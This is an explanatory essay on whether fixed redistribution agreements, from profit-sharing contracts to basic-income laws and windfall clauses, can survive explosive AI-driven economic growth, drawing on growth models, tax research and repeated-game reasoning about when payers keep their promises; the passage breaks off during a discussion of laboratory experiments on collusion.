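# Can fixed redistribution agreements survive rapid AI-driven growth?

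## What is a fixed redistribution agreement, and what would count as its lasting?

In September 2025, the South Korean memory-chip maker SK hynix agreed with its union to pay workers a tenth of its operating profit every year for ten years. Demand from AI companies then multiplied those profits, so the same tenth began to transfer far more money from the company's owners to its workers.

A fixed redistribution agreement is a law, contract, treaty or pledge that sets in advance how the parties will share gains, whether by a sum, a share or a formula. The payer gives up part of its gains, and the recipient receives that part. The parties usually assume that the future will look roughly like the recent past, but advanced AI makes that assumption less reliable than it used to be. Some economic models imply that AI could make whole economies grow ten times faster than they do now, and it has already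 brought a few companies a windfall, meaning a gain much larger than the parties expected when they set the terms. The growth surprise is the gap between the growth the parties expected and the growth that came. The question is whether an agreement signed before a large growth surprise can survive it.

A redistribution agreement can fix an amount of money or a share of revenue. A government might promise every citizen $1,000 a year, or it might promise citizens 2 percent of what it collects in company taxes. If that revenue rises tenfold, the $1,000 payment stays the same and the 2 percent share is worth ten times as much, though the terms of both agreements are unchanged. A yearly budget is not a fixed agreement in this sense, because the legislature sets a new one each year.

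### Who promises what to whom

The main difference between one kind of agreement and another is what happens to a payer who stops paying.

A fixed redistribution agreement between a state and its citizens is usually a law. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey the schemes that economists have proposed for a world where machines can do all essential work. These include a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone, and universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in productive assets. They expect schemes that spread the income from capital, including computers and robots, to produce the most lasting cut in inequality. Such a scheme becomes a fixed agreement once the law sets the rate in advance. The state both owes the money and writes the law, so a citizen's protection is mostly political.

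When a company signs a contract with its workers, the workers have some power to enforce it because they can sue or strike, though the company can hire elsewhere. When a company makes a promise to the public, such as giving away a set share of its profits above some enormous threshold, the recipients are not a defined group. The public has not signed anything and may have no standing in court.

States can also make agreements with each other. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a deal in which the United States and China agree to a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. No court has authority over both countries, so the deal has to hold by some other means.

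### What counts as lasting

An agreement's text can stay in force long after it has stopped serving its purpose. Suppose a state promises each citizen $6,000 a year, enough to pay a year's rent on a cheap room. If the law still stands twenty years later and the money still pays the rent, the agreement has lasted in the full sense. If the law stands and the treasury pays in full and on time, but the money covers only three weeks' rent, the text has survived but its purpose is lost. If parliament has cut or suspended the payment, or narrowed who qualifies, the text has been changed or broken.

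Fast growth may well make the middle case the usual one, and anyone who looks only for broken promises will miss it. An agreement can also defeat its purpose by paying too much. For example, if a company shares profits to keep its engineers, a windfall could give them enough money to retire.

A change to an agreement's text does not necessarily mean the agreement has failed. In a renegotiation, both parties accept new terms, willingly or under pressure, and those terms may serve the agreement's purpose when the old ones no longer could. A party deviates when it takes more than the agreement allows, whether by openly breaching it, hiding profits or redefining terms. Renegotiation and deviation can be hard to tell apart from outside, particularly when the recipient accepts less after the payer threatens to deviate.

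All this assumes that we can identify the agreement's purpose. The parties often had different purposes. A union may have wanted a fair share for its members, while the company wanted to avoid strikes. The best evidence is what they wrote and said at signing, before either knew who would gain. It also matters whether the agreement faced any test. Thirty years of steady 2 percent growth show very little about how an agreement would fare in a boom. A deal with an expiry date counts as having lasted if it pays in full through a windfall and then ends on schedule.

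### What explosive growth is, and why some models predict it

Explosive growth means the whole economy grows many times faster than the few percent a year of recent history. Economists often set the threshold at 20 to 30 percent a year or more. An economy that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 35 years at 2 percent and about three years at 25 percent. Over a ten-year contract, an economy growing at 2 percent gets 22 percent bigger, while one growing at 25 percent reaches more than nine times its original size.

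*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025) is the standard survey of the models. It starts from today's economy. Production mostly requires both machines and workers, so a firm that keeps adding machines without adding people soon gets little from the extra ones. People are the scarce input, and their number does not grow with output. Growth therefore depends on technology that makes each worker more productive, which has improved by about 2 percent a year in rich countries.

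Now let machines do the workers' jobs as well. In the simplest version of the model, output is Y = AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are how much each produces. Machines can now build machines without waiting for anyone, and the stock grows at the rate sA − d, where s is the share of output that people reinvest and d is the rate at which machines wear out. To put illustrative numbers on it: if a machine produces its own cost in a year (A = 1), people reinvest 30 percent and 5 percent of machines wear out, growth is 25 percent a year. No new invention is needed for that. If technology also improves, so that A rises, the growth rate itself keeps climbing. (The share of income that goes to labour falls toward zero along the way, which has consequences of its own for recipients.)

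Shortages of land and minerals would slow this, but growth could still be fast. Natural resources earn under 5 percent of income today. If that share were held at 5 percent, Trammell and Korinek's formula gives long-run growth of twenty times the rate of technical progress, so 1 percent progress would yield 20 percent growth. With capital's present share of about a third and a fixed number of workers, the same progress would yield about 1.5 percent growth.

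Replacing researchers is a separate step, and its effects in the models are much less certain. Ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances, and doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the progress. Automated research keeps speeding itself up only if the gain from extra research effort outweighs the rising difficulty. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the gain is only about a third of what that would take. Estimates for computer chips and AI software are above the threshold, though, which is why some people expect the feedback to start in the AI industry. If machines replace both workers and researchers, more output funds more machines and more research, and both raise output again. Growth in the survey's main model then accelerates no matter how hard ideas are to find, at least until some natural resource runs short.

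### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

The main reply is that an economy needs many different tasks done, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The survey's task model allows a rough calculation of how strong this reply is. Suppose people do every task at first, and tasks substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of 0.5, a common assumption). If unlimited machines then take over half of the tasks and all the workers move to the other half, output rises fourfold and stops there. With machines for 90 percent of tasks, the limit is a hundredfold. Even with plentiful machines, sustaining growth of 25 percent a year would require automating roughly a tenth of the *remaining* tasks every year, compared with about 1 percent a year for growth of 2 percent.

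Much of the dispute is over how quickly the last human tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti (2026), as summarised in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), find that automation brings explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link" in production. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues (2026) find that growth can be explosive even with bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. Daron Acemoglu is more sceptical. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports his estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. He lowers that ceiling to under 0.53 percent because some tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success, which makes them hard for AI to learn.

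Adopting a new technology also takes time. Growiec and colleagues point out that firms must reorganise their work and make other investments before they benefit from it, and that productivity often dips first.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put dates on the range in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a newer working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. They model three paths for the United States to 2030, in which output ends up 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent above what it would have been without AI. In the most extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year, enough to double the economy in five years but still below the usual threshold for explosive growth. They assign no probabilities to the paths. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics and much of the feedback from AI research into more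 automation, so it could not have produced explosive growth with any inputs. It is better read as a picture of the next four years than as evidence on the long run.

### Where growth and forecasts stand in late 2026

Economic data do not yet show explosive growth. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). That is good but not exceptional, since the average since 1947 is 3.1 percent (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). At the end of 2025, growth was just 0.2 percent (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, compared with 3.5 percent in 2025, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in October in *IMF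 raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

AI has meanwhile progressed faster than nearly everyone predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, guessed that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two passed that by July. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

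For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May when AI would outperform strong professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming that, the median expert named 2050 and the median superforecaster named 2047. Given how such panels have erred lately, the true date may well be earlier. But the milestone leaves out physical work, and it concerns what AI can do rather than how firms have used it.

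Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) base their argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on that last distinction. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mostly by people and organisations. In their example, AI may find drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and its results on open-ended tasks such as research. Because the essay announces a research programme, it contains more argument than measurement, but the GDP figures fit its view reasonably well.

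Those figures also fit the opposite view. Trammell and Korinek observe that if growth takes off because AI automates research, the theory predicts very little advance warning in ordinary economic data. So parties who sign an agreement in 2026 cannot tell from this year's growth rate whether such a takeoff is coming.

AI companies can, however, have a windfall without a surge in national growth. American investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter, according to the first official estimate (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). But much of the AI spending went to imports, according to Econbrowser, so the net boost to American output was much smaller. The AI companies are also still small relative to the economy. Yearly revenue of $100 billion is about a third of one percent of American output. If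 it quadrupled within a year, and every dollar counted as new domestic output, it would add about one percentage point to growth. That same year could greatly increase the payments due from a company that had promised away a tenth of its profits. A profit-sharing contract can therefore face unexpectedly fast growth before a promise to all citizens tied to national income does.

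## What does fast growth do to a promise that nobody breaks?

Even if every payer is honest, pays on time and never asks for new terms, ten years of fast growth can leave both sides with an outcome they did not have in mind when they signed. That outcome depends on what the terms tie the payment to.

### Seven promises over ten years

Suppose an economy has an output of 100 when the agreement is signed, measured in constant purchasing power. Workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. After ten years at 2 percent growth, output is 122, and workers still get 60 percent of it. After ten years at 25 percent, output is 931, but suppose machines do so much of the work by then that workers' share has fallen to 20 percent. The table shows each yearly payment, with its share of output in brackets.

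| Promise | At signing | Ten years at 2% growth | Ten years at 25% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum, with prices rising 2% a year | 5 (5%) | 4.1 (3.4%) | 4.1 (0.4%) |
| Fixed sum indexed to prices | 5 (5%) | 5 (4.1%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| A tenth of wages | 6 (6%) | 7.3 (6%) | 18.6 (2%) |
| An eighth of profits | 5 (5%) | 6.1 (5%) | 93 (10%) |
| A tenth of profits above 60 | 0 | 0 | 69 (7.4%) |
| An eighth of profits, capped at 10 | 5 (5%) | 6.1 (5%) | 10 (1.1%) |
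| Ownership of an eighth of all capital, stake maintained | 5 (5%) | 6.1 (5%) | 93 (10%) |
| The same stake, diluted | 5 (5%) | 5 (4.1%) | 10 (1.1%) |

(Profits here mean all income from capital.)

Indexing a fixed sum to prices protects only its purchasing power. After ten years, the recipient can afford the same basket of goods in an economy that has grown ninefold. The agreement still works if the parties wanted to keep people fed, but hardly at all if they wanted to share the gains. Even the basket is less secure than it seems, because a price index is an average. Fast growth would probably make machine-made goods cheap and well-placed land expensive, so a falling index could cut the payment while rents rose.

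A levy on wages is harder to judge because its revenue triples as total wages grow, but falls by two thirds as a share of output. Labour's share of output would have to drop below about 6.4 percent for the levy to raise less than it did at signing. Recipients might not notice a loss until they compared themselves with the owners of capital.

With a promised share of profits, the payment overshoots instead. The payer agreed to a share that came to 5 and now pays 93, partly because output grew and partly because capital's share of output doubled. SK hynix's bonus deal is a promise of this type within a single company.

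A payment owed only above a threshold costs nothing in ordinary times, so it is easy to sign but goes untested until the windfall comes. Windfall clauses, by which AI companies would pledge part of any exceptional profits, have this form. The size of the payment depends heavily on whether the threshold rises with output. In the example, the threshold stays at 60 and the payment after fast growth is 69. If the parties had set the threshold at 60 percent of output, the payment would be 19.

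A cap does the opposite by turning a share into a fixed sum just when growth exceeds what the parties expected. If capital's share rises evenly over the ten years, the payment in the example reaches its cap in the third year and stays there.

An ownership stake earns as much as the profit share only if it remains an eighth of all capital, so the recipients must reinvest at the same rate as the other owners. If owners invest 30 percent of output in new machines, the recipients can spend about 58 of their 93. If they spend everything while the other owners keep investing, and capital grows in line with output, their share falls from an eighth to about one seventy-fifth and earns 10 instead of 93. Their share also shrinks if the stake covers only the companies that existed at signing and most of the growth comes from new ones.

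### How far the labour share has fallen, and could fall

The American labour share was already at its lowest on record in mid-2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That figure alone does not show how much of the fall AI caused.

In the most extreme path that Korinek and colleagues modelled, the labour share falls from 60 percent (their measure starts higher) to 45 percent by 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Output ends up 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI. If output without AI is 100, total wages are 45 percent of 132, or 59.4, almost the same as the 60 they would have been. A fund financed by a tenth of wages would therefore collect about the same amount as it would without AI, although the economy would be about a third larger.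 With unemployment at nearly 12 percent, it might also have many more people to support.

### Why compute and robots could collect nearly all the income

On that path, people still do most of the work. Growiec and colleagues model what happens when they no longer do. In their model, output (Y) requires both physical capital (K), which covers every machine that does something physical, including computers and robots, and cognitive work (S), the instructions those machines follow. Each is of little use without the other. For example, a crane needs an operator, and extra operators add little without more cranes. People (H) and AI software both supply cognitive work, so Y = F(K, S), with S = G(H, AI).

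As long as AI is only a tool that people must direct, human input limits how much cognitive work gets done, however much software there is. Scarce inputs earn the income in this model, so workers keep a stable share, capital gets the rest, and the share that goes to AI software shrinks toward zero. The long run looks the same if AI completely takes over some essential tasks but not others, because the remaining tasks become the bottleneck and pay for them rises. The owners of AI software may still do very well for years before the economy reaches that point.

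The result changes once AI can do every essential task. Cognitive work no longer needs people, and copying software costs almost nothing, so the economy can have as much cognitive work as its computers can run, and hardware becomes the scarce input. For illustration, suppose hardware and cognitive work have equal weight and substitute poorly for each other (an elasticity of 0.5). When the economy has equal amounts of both, each earns half of all income. When cognitive work is nine times as plentiful as hardware, hardware earns 90 percent. As cognitive work becomes still more plentiful relative to hardware, hardware's share approaches 100 percent, while the shares of human labour and AI software both go to zero.

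Growiec and colleagues argue that a fixed basic income would soon become irrelevant. A token tax, a charge on the text and other output that AI models generate, falls on software, whose share of income is disappearing. They conclude that only policies that redistribute the income from hardware, or its ownership, will keep reducing inequality. One such policy is a basic income that rises with capital income and draws on capital taxes. Another is universal basic capital, in which each person's stake grows with the capital stock and so needs no indexing, though people must not be able to sell their stakes or buy other people's. The state could also auction permits to build computers and robots, which amount to a capital tax that is harder to evade because owners pay before they build.

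That "only" is a little too strong. According to the paper's summary of results, taxes on consumption, land and energy still reduce inequality in a fully automated economy, though by less. The result also depends on cognitive work continuing to grow faster than hardware, but one of the paper's baseline assumptions is that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. If their growth rates were exactly equal, hardware's share would settle below one, the owners of AI software would keep a lasting part of income, and a token tax would continue to raise money.

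Growiec and colleagues deliberately do not model how much people choose to save or how much monopoly power AI companies have. They assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes, and that people save enough to keep growth going. They also leave out politics, apart from a remark that owners would lobby to make the basic income grow more slowly than their own revenue. The model has no dates, so we cannot use it to tell whether the labour share takes ten years or fifty to collapse, which matters a great deal for a ten-year contract. A token tax that is useless in the long run might work well within those ten years, because the income of AI software could rise sharply before hardware becomes the bottleneck.

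### Which taxes would still raise money

A state that promises a share of its revenue needs to have revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how the main tax bases would hold up. The most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when its after-tax reward falls. The numerator is the labour share, which sets the limit even if nobody works less. The denominator allows for the work that people give up as the tax rises.

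If ε is 0.5, a tax on labour can raise at most 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent. When the labour share is 20 percent, it can raise at most 18 percent, and that would take a tax rate of 91 percent. American governments now collect about 25 percent of output in taxes of all kinds. With the same ε, a tax on labour alone could not raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29 percent.

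As long as people still do most of the spending, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. A constant 25 percent tax on spending is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent levy on existing wealth, since both are taxed when spent. It does not discourage saving, because the rate is the same whenever people spend. If it replaced every other American tax, the rate would have to be about 37.5 percent.

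This seems to conflict with Growiec and colleagues, who rank consumption taxes below capital taxes. But they ask which policy reduces inequality most, while Korinek and Lockwood also count the investment a tax discourages. Korinek and Lockwood don't object to a token tax if only final consumers pay it, and they would mostly leave taxes on computing hardware for a later stage.

That stage comes when most output never reaches a human consumer. A few owners may have more than they could ever want to spend, or AI systems may control the capital themselves, and nearly all output is reinvested in more machines. There is then little consumption to tax, so the state has to take part of the capital directly. If it takes too much now, less capital will be left to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year, no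 matter how productive the AI is. A rate fixed by law could therefore still be right if growth differed from what lawmakers expected.

That depends on a convenient assumption about preferences. Under an assumption that Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, the best rate is about 11 percent if the AI's capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax. If it grows by 100 percent a year, the same formula gives a best rate of 31 percent.

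### What should a stake be a stake in?

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth keeps concentrating unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, a shortage of people to use extra machines has limited capital's share of income, but robots that need no people remove that limit. Without redistribution, they expect almost everything to end up with whoever is richest at the time of the change, or with their heirs. They see a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent this.

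The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In their data for the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Private companies, which most people cannot invest in, hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. If a government gave every citizen shares in today's listed companies, they could miss much of an AI windfall even though every share remained valid.

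Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 percent. Unless machines can replace people perfectly at everything, it would reach 100 percent only if capital kept growing faster than labour forever. Investors will keep adding machines only while the return compensates them for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year, and for the value that the machines lose. Rapid progress makes last year's chips obsolete, so that loss could be 30 percent a year. Each new machine would then have to earn about 33 percent a year, however many there already were. Albrecht thinks that capital's share might well stop at 60, 70 or 80 percent. This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share goes to zero, but a labour share between 20 and 40 percent would still cut a wage-based fund's share of output by one to two thirds.

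His objection to the tax matters more here. If savers insist on 5 percent after tax, a 20 percent tax on capital income means machines have to earn 6.25 percent before tax. Investors then build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines to use earn less. The same applies to the profit share in the table if the whole economy has to pay it. The figure of 93 assumes the promise did not slow investment, but in Albrecht's model it would.

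People may keep paying for things because a human makes or performs them. Trammell considers this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Once machine-made goods are abundant, a concert ticket may be worth more than another doubling of everything else, and labour's share could even approach 100 percent. He doubts that it will. The spending could go to beaches, patented goods or military equipment instead, and people might prefer to spend their time on better machine-made entertainment than at a concert. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American output today, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6 percent. Trammell offers arguments rather than measurements, but those figures show how far human performance would have to grow to support a levy on wages. Wages could still rise while labour's share fell.

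The economist Garett Jones has sketched the opposite outcome, reported in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), in which capital becomes so abundant that it is free, like air, and its share of income falls to zero. A share of profits would then pay nothing. The post presents this as a thought experiment. For that to happen, investors would have to keep building machines that earned them nothing, and in Albrecht's model they stop long before that.

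In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions the assumption that human property rights would survive in a world where AI systems do everything better than people. Without those rights, an ownership stake would be as worthless as any other promise. If they did survive, he expects such abundance that a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort. On that view, the price-indexed sum in the table does not fail so badly, since 0.5 percent of a much larger output still buys what 5 percent bought before. That is right if the aim is a decent living, but Trammell and Patel care about inequality itself, partly because they want political power as well as income to remain widely spread.

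### When the gains arise in another country

The analysis so far assumes that whoever made the promise can claim a share of the payer's gains, which may not be true for most countries. Growiec and colleagues subtract foreigners' share of capital and AI income before counting what residents have. In the running example, capital earns 80 percent of output after ten years of fast growth. Suppose foreigners own three quarters of the capital and the promise covers only residents' profits, which are then 20 percent of output. An eighth of those profits is 2.5 percent of output, a quarter of what the table shows. Inequality within the country may even fall, because the largest fortunes are abroad, but residents have less to live on.

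A state can usually tax profits that foreigners earn on its territory. But when a Portuguese insurer replaces its clerks with an AI model that runs in the United States, it pays a subscription fee instead of taxable Portuguese wages, and most of the profit on that fee arises abroad. Some of that profit may be hard to locate at all. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI is more complicated to tax than a physical machine because it is intangible, mobile and built into many different services.

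Fast growth also makes it easier for capital to leave. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor can respond by putting all new investment in the other country, without moving any machines. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of it in around a decade. At 25 percent, this takes less than two years. Today's tax havens have few workers, which keeps their real economies small and leaves them open to sanctions. Robot factories would not need the workers, so a haven could grow large enough to threaten the countries that tried to punish it.

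An international agreement to tax capital everywhere would solve this, though Trammell and Patel expect it to become harder to reach. Land and other natural resources cannot leave, but they earn too little to support a large promise, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's. It would be more practical for a single country to base what companies pay on their sales there. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base each company's contribution to a universal basic capital fund on its domestic sales, and Korinek and Lockwood's tax on AI services would apply where the customer lives.

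Both depend on residents having money to spend. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones by importing equipment and making their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end this catch-up. If a country's people own little capital anywhere and their wages stop growing, domestic sales will not grow much, no matter how large profits abroad become.

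## When does it pay to keep the agreement?

After ten years of fast growth, the owners who promised an eighth of their profits would save far more by stopping payment than they would have at signing. If no court or government can make them pay, the agreement must be self-enforcing to last, meaning each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off.

Economists study such agreements as repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice every year and can react to what the others did before. A payer who stops saves that year's payment, but the arrangement then breaks down, and the payer may face strikes, departing staff, sanctions or angry voters, depending on who the recipients are. The payer keeps paying if the one-time gain from stopping is smaller than the future loss.

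### A small model of the payer's choice

The model below is an illustration, not a result from the literature, though its parts are standard. A payer's income grows at rate g, and it has promised a share s of that income. If it stops paying, it keeps everything for one year and then loses a share b of its income in every later year. It puts weight δ on next year relative to this year. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra income loses value as the payer gets richer. At γ = 0, an extra dollar is worth the same at any income, while at γ = 2, it is worth a quarter as much to a payer who is twice as rich.

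A payer who keeps the agreement has 1 − s of its income every year. One who breaks it has all of its income for a year and 1 − b of it afterwards. Growth multiplies the utility of each successive year by (1 + g)^(1−γ), so growth and impatience combine into a single weight, x = δ(1 + g)^(1−γ). If x is below one, we can add up both streams and multiply by 1 − x. The payer keeps paying if

u(1 − s) ≥ (1 − x)·u(1) + x·u(1 − b).

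The right-hand side is an average of the one good year and all the worse years that follow, and x is the weight on the worse ones. When x is close to one, the payer will tolerate a share almost as large as b. (It will never tolerate more than b, since it would then be better off after the breakdown.)

With γ = 2, utility is u(c) = −1/c and the condition becomes 1/(1 − s) ≤ 1 + x·b/(1 − b). Let δ be 0.97 and b be 0.2. At 2 percent growth, x is 0.95 and the largest share the agreement can sustain is about 19 percent. At 25 percent growth, x is 0.78 and the largest share is about 16 percent. Growth weakens the agreement because the payer expects to be much richer by the time the punishment arrives. If its income is ten times as large, losing a fifth of it means losing ten times as many dollars, but each dollar is worth a hundredth as much to the payer, so the lost utility is a tenth as large.

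The table shows how the largest share changes with other assumptions about the breakdown.

| What happens after the payer stops | Largest share at 2% growth | Largest share at 25% growth |
|---|---|---|
| It loses a fifth of its income for good, after one free year | 19% | 16% |
| It loses a tenth for good, after one free year | 10% | 8% |
| It loses a fifth for good, after three free years | 18% | 10% |
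| It loses a fifth for three years, then the old terms resume | 15% | 14% |

An eighth is 12.5 percent, so the owners would keep their promise in the first row at either growth rate. Halving the cost of a breakdown weakens the agreement far more than raising growth from 2 to 25 percent does. Both could easily happen at once, for example if AI replaced the workers who would have gone on strike.

In the third row, growth alone is enough to make the company break its promise. A company that moves profits into a subsidiary its union cannot inspect may have several years before anyone notices. Those years matter little if growth is slow, but if growth is fast, they are the years when the company is poorest and so values the money most.

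The last row accounts for the fact that carrying out a threat usually hurts both sides. After a breach, the recipients may prefer to make up with the payer and start again, and a payer who expects this has less to fear from breaking the agreement. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, shows that fair division can survive this problem. Two parties split a surplus every period, and each agreement becomes the default for the next period, so giving way once sets a harmful precedent. If both parties are patient and lose little by holding firm, there are equilibria in which each insists on half in almost every period and neither could gain much by renegotiating. The same game also has worse equilibria, so the result shows only that fair division is possible.

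### When growth makes the promise stronger

Whether growth weakens the agreement depends on γ. With γ = 0, the condition reduces to s ≤ δ(1 + g)b, and lasting growth strengthens the agreement because the payer has more to lose. A payer with δ = 0.75 would keep a promise of up to 15 percent at 2 percent growth and up to 19 percent at 25 percent growth. With γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility, growth has no effect because the future loss grows in dollars exactly as fast as each dollar becomes less valuable to the payer. At δ = 0.97, the limit is about 19 percent at any growth rate.

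A household or a government that lives off its income probably has a γ well above zero. A company whose shareholders hold many other investments has a γ closer to zero, but it discounts future profits at the interest rate r, so for a company x = (1 + g)/(1 + r). If its profits grow by 2 percent and the interest rate is 5 percent, it will tolerate a share of up to 19 percent (with b still at 0.2). If its profits grow by 25 percent and the interest rate has risen to 40 percent, the limit is 18 percent. *Cyclical Markups*, a paper on how firms' profit margins move with the economy, makes a similar point about price-fixing firms, which care less about future punishment when rates of return rise.

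A chipmaker whose profits are soaring while interest rates stay ordinary has unusually strong reasons to keep its promises if it expects the growth to last. Those reasons would be weaker if the whole economy were growing that fast, because interest rates would probably rise too.

### A boom that will end

Suppose instead that a payer with γ = 0 and δ = 0.75 has one extraordinary year and expects to return to normal. It has promised a tenth of its income and would lose a fifth after a breakdown, so breaking the agreement makes it worse off by a tenth of normal income in every later year. Those losses are worth 0.3 of a normal year's income today. If this year's income is more than three times the normal level, a tenth of it exceeds 0.3 and the payer does better to stop. If the boom were permanent, the future losses would triple as well and the payer would have no new reason to stop. (A payer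 with δ = 0.97 would resist until its income reached about 32 times normal.)

With γ = 2 this reverses, so a short boom makes the agreement safer and lasting growth weakens it. Money is worth less to the payer in a boom year, which makes handing over a tenth of it relatively painless. A company and a government could therefore respond to the same AI boom in opposite ways.

The best-known work on short booms is about cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep their prices high. Unlike in a redistribution agreement, every member can cheat and members don't need to pay each other. But most countries outlaw cartels, so no court will enforce the deal and members have to rely on the threat of retaliation.

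Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, consider N identical firms that share a monopoly profit equally. A firm that cuts its price slightly captures the whole market for one period and earns an extra N − 1 times its share of the profit. The other firms then compete so hard that no firm profits again. Demand varies at random from period to period, so high demand today raises the gain from cheating without changing the expected future loss. If demand is high enough, the gain would exceed the loss.

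The cartel can survive at that point by lowering its price until cheating is no longer worthwhile, then raising it again when demand falls. A price war breaks out only if the members have to choose between full cooperation and none. This suggests that a redistribution agreement is more likely to survive a short boom if the parties can adjust the payment.

Rotemberg and Saloner take their evidence from a railroad cartel that carried grain from Chicago to New York. The worst price wars between 1880 and 1886 came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the railroads shipped between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels a year. In the other four years they shipped between 2.2 and 4.1 million. Price cuts could have attracted the extra grain, so they also checked the harvests and how long ice had closed the competing lake route, and found that demand was probably high in the price-war years. They cite similar evidence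 from American carmakers, whose prices looked competitive in the boom of 1955 and collusive in the years just before and after.

Seven years of one cartel is weak evidence. Rojas reports in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* that a later study of the same railroads found better support for a rival theory. In that theory, price wars start when demand is unexpectedly low and firms cannot tell whether someone has cheated.

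Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, drop the assumption that today's demand is no guide to tomorrow's. In their model, demand follows a cycle that firms can foresee. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to cooperate when demand is falling, because there is less future profit to protect. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. Rotemberg and Saloner had anticipated this. They noted that a cartel might hold together in a boom if its members expected high demand to continue.

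A redistribution agreement may then be most at risk when the payer decides that the windfall has peaked. Its income is still very high, so stopping payments saves a lot, and it expects to gain much less from future cooperation.

Two extensions show how growth can weaken cartels after all. In *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, Fabra (2003) limits how much each firm can produce. If the limits are tight, firms in a boom can sell nearly everything they make even during a price war, so retaliation does little harm and cooperation is hardest while demand is rising. In the small model, b falls in a boom. For a union the opposite may hold, since a strike hurts a chipmaker most when customers are waiting. In *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, Vasconcelos adds new firms that are attracted by a growing market. The established firms may then prefer a price war because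 it delays the new firms' entry.

### What people do when the stakes jump

Rojas tested the theory in a laboratory with 288 participants, mostly students, who played in fixed pairs for 33 rounds. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate or cheat. Demand was high in 20 percent of rounds, medium in 60 percent and low in 20 percent, and in one version of the game players knew the level before they chose. Under the theory, the cooperation a player lost by cheating was worth about 16 points. Cheating on a cooperative partner gained 17 points in a high-demand round but only 5 in a medium-demand round.

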